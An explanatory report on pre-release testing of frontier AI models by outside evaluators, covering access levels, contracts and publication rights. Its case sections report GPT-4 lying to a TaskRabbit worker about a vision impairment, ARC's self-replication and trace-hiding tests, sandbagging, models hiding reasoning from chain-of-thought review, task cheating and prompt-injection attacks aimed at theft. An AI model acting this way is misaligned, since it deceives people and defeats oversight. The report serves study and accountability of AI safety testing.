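# Testing AI models before release: how outside researchers get access and what they may publish

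## What outside testing before release involves

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train and release AI models. They test their models before release, a practice known as pre-deployment evaluation. Since 2019, some have also let in outside evaluators, which are people or organisations that the developer does not employ and that test its models or review its claims about their safety. (OpenAI calls them "assessors".) Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders with non-public access typically work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer has a large say in when they test, what they test and what they publish.

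Researchers usually evaluate a model by giving it a set of questions or staged scenarios and analysing its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others test for bad behaviour such as lying or going beyond an assigned task. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that ends when the developer decides whether to release the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure a result holds outside the test setting.

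### From training to release

OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 is a convenient example. The steps overlap, and developers repeat some of them.

A developer can give outside testers a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, well before launch. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, according to its post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and for GPT-5 it also shared some of its own test results so that testers could see where the model had improved. Early access gives testers more time, but the public gets a later checkpoint, so the findings may be less relevant to the released model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that open-ended outside testing is most valuable on a version representative of the released model, because an earlier one may have quirks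 that disappear.

A developer's own staff and systems often start using a model before the public does, which is called internal deployment. Some models are never released publicly. OpenAI wrote at Astra's launch that it had rolled the model out internally weeks earlier. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra first had to pass a set of alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions and restrictions), followed by a period of restricted internal use. Brundage and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny should cover internal deployment too, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, so they may well start testing after staff have begun using the model.

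Meanwhile the developer adds safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and surrounding it with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block misuse. Because evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task, developers also train a helpful-only version to answer every request, including harmful ones. For example, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary capability, while the fully trained model kept refusing. An outside evaluator can use the helpful-only version to measure capability and the finished version to test whether the safeguards hold.

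The internal tests follow the same division. Developers first check whether a model crosses a capability threshold they set in advance. If it does, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute to both stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and expert assessments. In the expert assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections, partly with outside help.

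The system card, the developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests, is the last document before launch. It is also one of the main places where the public can read outsiders' findings, usually as summarised by the developer. OpenAI published Astra's card on release day, 3 September, and amended it on three later dates that month. OpenAI released the model in stages. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get it first and paying subscribers within days, with the strongest cyber capabilities reserved for a small group of trusted testers. Anyone with an account can then probe the product. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment happens at this point, using public products and public information.

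### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The standard terms for what a tester can see come from software security. Casper, Kolt and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

A tester with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The tester can reword a refused request until the model complies, but cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model itself or from a filter around it.

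Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. A tester who sees these probabilities can tell when a new wording has made a forbidden answer more likely, even if the model still refuses, and can keep refining that wording.

White-box access means full access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity. A tester can then fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) to find out whether it has a harmful ability that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the tester can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. They use a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to background information: training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. An evaluator might have either white-box or outside-the-box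 access without the other.

The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Ordinary users usually see a summary of it or nothing. OpenAI let several outside organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought directly so they could look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. It is uncertain how long this method will remain useful, because OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there.

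In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that the known voluntary tests of leading private models had been mainly black-box. OpenAI's account from late 2025 describes also giving outsiders access to helpful-only models and chains of thought, though by default it still gives them the version intended for the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) says that outsiders still often get limited access, little information and little time, and proposes three graded levels of access as a common scale.

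### Four kinds of outside work

People use "testing", "red teaming" and "auditing" almost interchangeably, but the activities answer different questions and need different access.

Measuring capabilities means finding out what a model can do. An outside tester may bring its own test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, or just its expertise. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and to score how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

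Red teaming tests a model's safeguards by attacking them. For Astra, the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model would encounter while working, to make it steal data or move money. OpenAI reported an estimated success rate of 8.5% when attackers had 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. These rates measure the strength of the defences, while capability testing assesses how much damage the model could do once someone got past them.

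A third party can also review the developer's methods without running any tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them through further training. Few organisations outside the big developers have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its procedure and results with outside reviewers. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Such reviews are cheaper than new testing, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that they cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

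An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard and ends in a formal opinion. It examines the company as much as the model. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors read governance records, interview staff and examine information security, as well as test models. Casper and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any structured evaluation of a model that aims to identify risks and improve transparency. The narrower sense is more useful here because a model can pass every test while its developer ignores its own safety policy, and only an audit in the narrower sense would check for that.

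### The outsiders

Non-profit evaluators do much of the specialised work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing such tests, she told TIME in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not give it. SecureBio tests models for knowledge and skills in biology that could help someone make a weapon. Transluce works on AI evaluation and oversight. These organisations are small, and it is unsettled how to fund them, how much access to give them and whom they should report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

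University researchers have long tested AI systems, though Casper and colleagues note that most academic work has used models whose weights and data are openly available. Companies such as Gray Swan and Scale AI sell evaluation as a service. Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that the United States government's AI institute had chosen it for that role. Government institutes test models with public money and sometimes with classified knowledge. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments belong to a ten-member network that also includes the European Union, Japan and Kenya, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

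Nearly all of these outsiders have worked from outside the developer's company. An embedded evaluator instead works in the developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026.

### Seeing and telling

In every case since 2019, it matters both what the outsiders could see and what they could tell the public. Having good access does not guarantee freedom to publish, or the reverse. A university researcher with an ordinary account sees little but can usually publish all of it, while an evaluator under contract may read a model's private reasoning and need permission to mention it.

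Developers usually require evaluators to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what the developer classes as confidential. OpenAI requires an NDA, and it reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer may also ask evaluators to redact a report, which means removing passages before publication. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted or summarised public versions, provided that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full text. Researchers without a contract worry that the developer may close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a developer's promise to do neither, as long as the researchers act in good faith and follow stated rules.

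### The arguments over access

Developers give several reasons for keeping access narrow. Training data, methods and weights are trade secrets on which the business depends, and the Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary. Every additional copy of a model, or login to it, is another thing to steal, and a stolen helpful-only model would not refuse harmful requests. Some findings are hazardous because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails can serve as instructions for breaking it. Developers already withhold particulars of how their models might assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The release schedule also limits access, since thorough testing takes weeks and a lot of computing power, but the version most worth testing is close to final and exists only shortly before launch.

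The case for outside testing starts with developers' conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues argue that because a developer wants to release quickly and also decides whether its model is too risky to release, its safety staff face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves," according to a write-up by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

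Even with perfect incentives, developers would miss some problems. People who work closely together come to share assumptions and stop voicing doubts, and no company employs experts in every field where its model might do harm. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is some evidence that outsiders help. OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation".

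The remaining argument for outside testing is that customers, insurers and legislators have to decide how far to rely on these models, but few of them could check a developer's safety claims even if they had the data. Brundage and colleagues compare them to investors, who rely on independent auditors to check company accounts they cannot inspect themselves.

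## The first arrangements: university partners for GPT-2 and the outside test of GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The versions ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI released the other three in May, August and November, and called this a staged release. Before releasing the larger versions publicly, it gave selected research groups access to them.

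### The GPT-2 partners and their terms

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues described the partnerships in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which OpenAI staff wrote together with some of the partners. There were four partners:

- Cornell University studied whether people believe disinformation written by a language model.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could misuse GPT-2.
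- The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", which are prompts designed to expose a model's biases.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model on specialised text.

OpenAI gave each partner the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. Partners that received the model had white-box access, which most outside testers of leading commercial models did not get in the following years.

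OpenAI also published a summary of its standard agreement. The licence was free, but the partner could use the model only for research purposes agreed in advance and couldn't pass it on. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end. The partner accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI limited its own.

The partner also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and get written approval to publish it. OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds, not just because the findings were embarrassing. The summary doesn't define safety grounds or name anyone who would settle a disagreement, so a partner's freedom to publish still depended partly on OpenAI's good faith.

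These agreements took a lot of negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models under the same terms. They also noted that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power.

### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell study. In an early experiment, people picked out GPT-2's better news articles before readers saw them. In one group, 72% of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said in August 2019 that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

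A follow-up experiment removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 articles with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a *Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read an article and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10:

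| Model size (parameters) | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the largest produced more articles with top scores. OpenAI had already published the smaller of the two, with 774 million parameters, in August, so the comparison gave a rough measure of how much releasing the largest would add to the existing risk.

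The Middlebury researchers tested what an extremist group with some technical skill could do with GPT-2. They fine-tuned it separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and generated about 50 samples from each model. The samples mostly kept to the ideology and vocabulary of their sources. The researchers ran them through a detector built on Grover, another language model from that year. The detector missed most of the fine-tuned text but almost never labelled human writing as machine-made, so the researchers concluded that a network of accounts would deserve suspicion if even one or two percent of its text tested positive. They cautioned that their sample was small.

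Solaiman and colleagues included reports from Cornell and Middlebury as appendices, but none from Oregon or Texas.

### Whether the findings affected the release

In August 2019, OpenAI said it planned to release the full GPT-2 model within a few months, but that a partner's findings could change this plan. It released the model in November, while acknowledging Middlebury's finding that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI wrote that Cornell's results made it "more inclined to release" because the full model seemed only slightly more credible than the one already public.

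OpenAI had other reasons to release the model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other developers had since released larger models. OpenAI also wanted to finish the staged release as planned, to give future developers a complete example to learn from. The partners' work informed the decision, but the published terms gave them no power to delay the release, and OpenAI might well have gone ahead without them.

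Outside researchers disagreed about the value of the exercise. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body that included OpenAI, called it "a useful experiment". Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had helped recreate GPT-2, objected that withholding the model slowed defenders more than imitators, since large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

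### GPT-4's expert red team

OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and sold access to the model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it that month and released it in March 2023. More than 50 experts took part, according to the system card included in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare.

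The experts worked with an early version of GPT-4 that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and with later versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI called their work "red teaming", but much of it was open-ended measurement of what the model could do. For example, experts on weapons proliferation asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research without reducing accuracy. But its longer answers tended to contain more mistakes, and the experts couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

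One red teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were available to buy. When the red teamer ordered one, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the red teamer's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had relied on the buyer's university connection or had made a mistake.

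OpenAI used the experts' findings to decide what to work on, and trained later versions to refuse dangerous requests more often. It acknowledged that its selection of experts was biased, since most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and the way it found them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. The public learned of the results mainly through OpenAI's summary, whose examples the company said it had cherry-picked to illustrate particular harms.

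### The Alignment Research Center's test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had the narrower task of testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources on its own. A model that could do this might be hard to shut down.

Because a language model only produces text, ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the code the model wrote. The model could also reason in writing before acting and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, running on a rented cloud server with a small budget, could make money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC also tested it on individual steps, including a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces of its activity.

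The best-known episode involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help solving one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This shows that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie to complete a task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), citing ARC's fuller report, reports that people gave the model a lot of help, so the episode is much weaker evidence that it could act alone.

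ARC concluded from these preliminary experiments that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating themselves autonomously. It published its own account on 17 March 2023 in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, which also covered tests of Anthropic's model Claude.

The conclusion had two large gaps. ARC received several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and further training on these tasks might have improved the model's performance. ARC also did not receive the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions. The test therefore gave some reassurance about the early models, but less about the public one. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning,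 but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

### Why METR said it had not audited the models

ARC's evaluation team later became METR. Some people thought its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were independent audits, and METR published a statement correcting this. It described the tests as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations" and said they did not provide meaningful oversight.

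The statement gave several reasons. All the work was under NDA, and METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release decision. METR also lacked the access to do a proper evaluation. For GPT-4, it quoted OpenAI's description of how it had been unable to fine-tune the model and had not had access to the final version. The companies had given METR some non-public access and computing credits for its research, but had made no lasting commitment to let it test future models.

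ARC published something about GPT-4, presumably with OpenAI's agreement. But an evaluator that needs permission to publish can't promise the public that it would report a bad result. The GPT-2 partners had better terms on paper, since OpenAI had agreed to withhold approval only for safety reasons.

### The 2024 survey of developers

In 2024, the blog AI Lab Watch examined how much outside evaluation the leading developers were using, in a post called *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Many people in AI safety thought METR had continuing access to models before release. The blog found that METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. (METR's regular work under contract came later.)

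The survey distinguished outside evaluation from outside red teaming. In red teaming, as the blog used the term, individual experts explore a model for perhaps ten hours each. In an evaluation, a specialist team runs tests it may have spent 10,000 hours developing. By these definitions, OpenAI's 50 experts had red-teamed GPT-4, and ARC had done an early form of evaluation.

Google DeepMind was the only developer that had recently let outsiders evaluate its models before release. It had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with groups that apparently included the British government's institute. Both models had been through safety training, and the groups could not fine-tune them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepMind reported that it gave the groups black-box access for several weeks, let them turn off the safety filters and paid them for their time. It published only high-level results.

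The blog could find no current arrangement for outside testing at OpenAI. In February 2023, OpenAI had written that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and had promised to say more that year. The blog found no follow-up except the disclosure of ARC's test. OpenAI's safety framework mentioned third-party audits of its evaluations but did not commit to letting outsiders test a model before release.

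**Anthropic** had no current arrangement either. Its safety policy mentioned external audits only among early ideas for more capable future models.

Meta said it had used outside red teamers to look for risks involving chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Microsoft said it was still building its capacity for outside red teaming. Like the other large American developers, both had promised the White House to use external red teaming, but the blog did not count this as a substitute for evaluation.

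AI Lab Watch wanted evaluators to get a version of the model without safety training, and ideally permission to fine-tune it. If specialists with that access can't get the model to do something dangerous, users of the public version probably can't either. The blog also called for some testing before internal deployment.

### Willingness or capacity

The developers had some practical reasons for the lack of testing. Anthropic said working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support" on its side. Someone involved in the tests, taking care not to break the NDA, later explained in an online discussion that Anthropic had been overhauling its systems, which made it difficult to keep the model running with proper access controls. Both organisations were also growing quickly and kept changing their contact people. These sound like the problems of a first attempt and would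 probably be easier to solve the second time.

Others doubted whether the outsiders were ready. An Anthropic researcher said that competent, widely respected third-party organisations were urgently needed, but that the company couldn't solve this problem directly. Another participant in the discussion reported hearing from a developer's employee that outside evaluators were very slow, and that the developer was far better at drawing out its models' abilities.

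METR accepted part of this criticism. A staff member wrote that METR could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading developer at short notice, and that developers understandably found this annoying. But the staff member considered companies' reluctance to share access and information a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. A developer could, for instance, ask METR to review its test plans or let one METR employee observe its work, and neither would require a full evaluation team. In response to the survey, a staff member at SecureBio, the biology evaluator, said that SecureBio would also like to test models before release.

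AI Lab Watch acknowledged that sharing a model earlier increased the risk of leaks about products and capabilities, but could not see why ordinary access through an interface should be difficult to provide. The shortage of evaluators was real, but it depended partly on the developers, because an evaluator has little reason to hire a team for tests that no developer has agreed to allow. METR had said in its statement that its decision to expand would depend partly on whether companies wanted to work with it and would give it the necessary access.

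## Testing under contract: METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio

OpenAI and Anthropic began working with outside evaluators more regularly in 2024. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists eleven reports produced in partnership with a developer between August 2024 and September 2026, and one earlier report, on GPT-4 and Claude. Apollo Research and SecureBio also tested some of the same companies' models. The evaluators' contracts with developers largely determine how much of this work the public can read.

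### From invitation to published report

A developer invites an evaluator shortly before launch, and the evaluator may decline if it lacks the staff. METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly in spring 2026 because it was short of capacity and gave priority to a longer pilot project with OpenAI. OpenAI gave this explanation in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI developers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks.

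An evaluator that accepts the work signs an NDA and agrees on compensation. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money, free use of its models or both, and says this compensation never depends on the results. METR accepts no money for this work, only access and tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for using a model). In the survey, OpenAI named only METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it. It did not name Apollo, SecureBio or the security company Irregular, all of which tested GPT-5.5.

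The developer then gives the evaluator an interface for sending prompts and tasks to the model. OpenAI sets a higher request limit for evaluators than for paying customers. On request, it can stop storing evaluators' prompts and the model's answers, which keeps the test questions private. OpenAI says this is not always technically possible before release.

Evaluators mostly run their own tests. METR's main test measures a model's "time horizon". METR has the model attempt a collection of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR used 170 tasks and got a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to almost 6 hours.

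A score like this could be misleading if, for instance, the developer had trained the model to hide its abilities. METR can't check that from outside, so it asks the developer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances and wrote that it had assumed they were true without independently verifying them, so its conclusion that the model posed little risk depended partly on them.

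After testing, the evaluator sends the developer preliminary results. OpenAI puts a summary or agreed excerpts in the system card. It lets the evaluator check summaries for factual accuracy, but has the final say over the card. The evaluator may also write its own report, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff must approve if it contains confidential information.

### Four weeks with GPT-5

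METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is the best documented example. According to the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

OpenAI therefore had six days to act on what METR had found, including three full working days between the weekend and the launch. It could have postponed the launch or tightened a filter. Retraining the model and asking METR to test it again would almost certainly have meant missing the date. The company told the Future of Life Institute that the outside tests finished after its staff had begun using GPT-5 widely.

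METR's head, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better testing methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of the model cheating on the tasks. METR also introduced its "assurance checklist", a list of questions for the developer, and said the answers made it more confident in its measurements.

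METR concluded that neither GPT-5 nor modestly improved versions of it were likely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by surviving and acquiring resources outside human control. OpenAI did not have to change anything in its last six days.

Lucas Sato of METR listed the published report's redactions in an online comment: details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. But readers would need some of the redacted material to judge how far METR had relied on OpenAI's assurances.

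### How long evaluators get

The same blogger compiled a list of other published test periods. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and the blogger spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors, though it quotes system cards and evaluators' reports for most entries. It covers only models with published test durations, and these may not be typical.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
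|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo | Less than one week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Unpublished; first checkpoint 12 days before launch |
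| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

OpenAI's survey answers broadly agree with the list. For o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI said the longest continuous access any evaluator received was more than two weeks but no more than three. METR shared preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November and published its report on 19 November, so OpenAI had even less time before publication than with GPT-5. METR's summary of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol describes its access in detail but doesn't give the duration.

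Anthropic acknowledged giving evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". The table shows no clear trend towards longer tests, even though evaluators had more to do. Newer models can work on a task for hours, and evaluators now also have to look for cheating and for signs that the model recognises that it is being tested.

### What OpenAI's contracts let it stop

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators and called them illustrative. The evaluator is a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another, so the excerpts probably come from more than one agreement, and a given evaluator may not have agreed to all of the published terms.

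Evaluators may use their work for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially. They must first submit it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI can therefore stop a report by refusing or by not replying. The excerpts give no grounds for refusal and no deadline. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI promised its GPT-2 partners that it would withhold approval only for safety reasons.

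**Outputs of unreleased models.** Under the contract, confidential information includes every model that OpenAI has not released to the general public, the model's outputs, and anything the evaluator creates by using it, such as transcripts, scores and analysis. The definition includes individual versions and snapshots, so releasing GPT-5 would not by itself end the confidentiality of results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version. OpenAI can therefore keep control of some of the most informative results even after launch.

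The evaluator must also keep the contract's terms confidential, along with almost anything it learns about OpenAI's business or technology during the work. OpenAI could use this clause to prevent an evaluator from warning another developer or from explaining publicly what rules it had agreed to. The evaluator may disclose information when a law or court requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure. A voluntary warning to a government would not obviously qualify for this exception.

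In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure. That is a long time in this industry, where OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 13 months after GPT-5. Trade secrets are an exception and stay confidential for as long as they remain secret, but the excerpt doesn't specify who decides what counts as one. Under this exception, a finding that revealed how OpenAI trains its models could stay unpublished indefinitely.

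**Results from the public version.** The same excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available model. In its survey answers, OpenAI likewise said evaluators could publish without approval if they tested the released model independently. If OpenAI blocked a report, the evaluator could therefore repeat the work after the launch. This limits OpenAI's power, but some findings would be hard to reproduce because a public model may refuse the relevant requests and usually hides its chain of thought.

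### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

The contracts set out what OpenAI may do, and METR described what happened in practice in a note to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer restrictions. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought. It also received updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software for tests.

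METR had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve METR's conclusions about safety. METR said it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and no other changes it considered problematic. It was also free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that was by then public.

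But METR warned that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had said much the same about its tests of GPT-4 and Claude three years earlier, when it had far less access.

METR still supported the arrangement. It thought that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and check reports for accidental leaks, and that both sides could learn from trial evaluations without the extra friction of formal oversight.

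The note is some evidence of OpenAI's good faith, since the company approved a text that described its own power to block publication. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat bad news, because METR's conclusions were fairly reassuring and the public might not know if OpenAI had blocked another evaluator's report. A contractual promise to review only for confidentiality would remove some of this doubt, but METR described only an informal promise.

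### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers nine developers. It draws on system cards and other public documents up to 3 June 2026, and on survey answers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. The table shows what the institute recorded for one recent model from each.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access | Payment | Publication |
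|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release checkpoints, with full chain of thought for alignment tests | Not specified | Not specified | Evaluator's report after company review; company summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, British and American institutes | Helpful-only model; chain of thought where needed | Two to three weeks | Offered to all | Evaluator's report after company review; OpenAI controls the system card |
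| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with relevant safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Yes | Company summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Helpful-only model | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; system card summarises Apollo's findings |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
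| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | None | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral | No public mention | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI had the widest range of testers and disclosed the most about its terms. Google DeepMind named its testers and paid them, but the institute recorded no arrangement for them to publish their own reports. Meta was the only one of these developers recorded as finishing its outside tests before broad internal deployment. OpenAI finished afterwards, as it had with GPT-5.

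The survey also listed two deeper levels of access as possible answers, either an interface for fine-tuning the model or direct access to its weights or internal activity. None of the developers that answered the question in the institute's three surveys from July 2025 to 2026 chose either. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and that limitation was therefore still common three years later.

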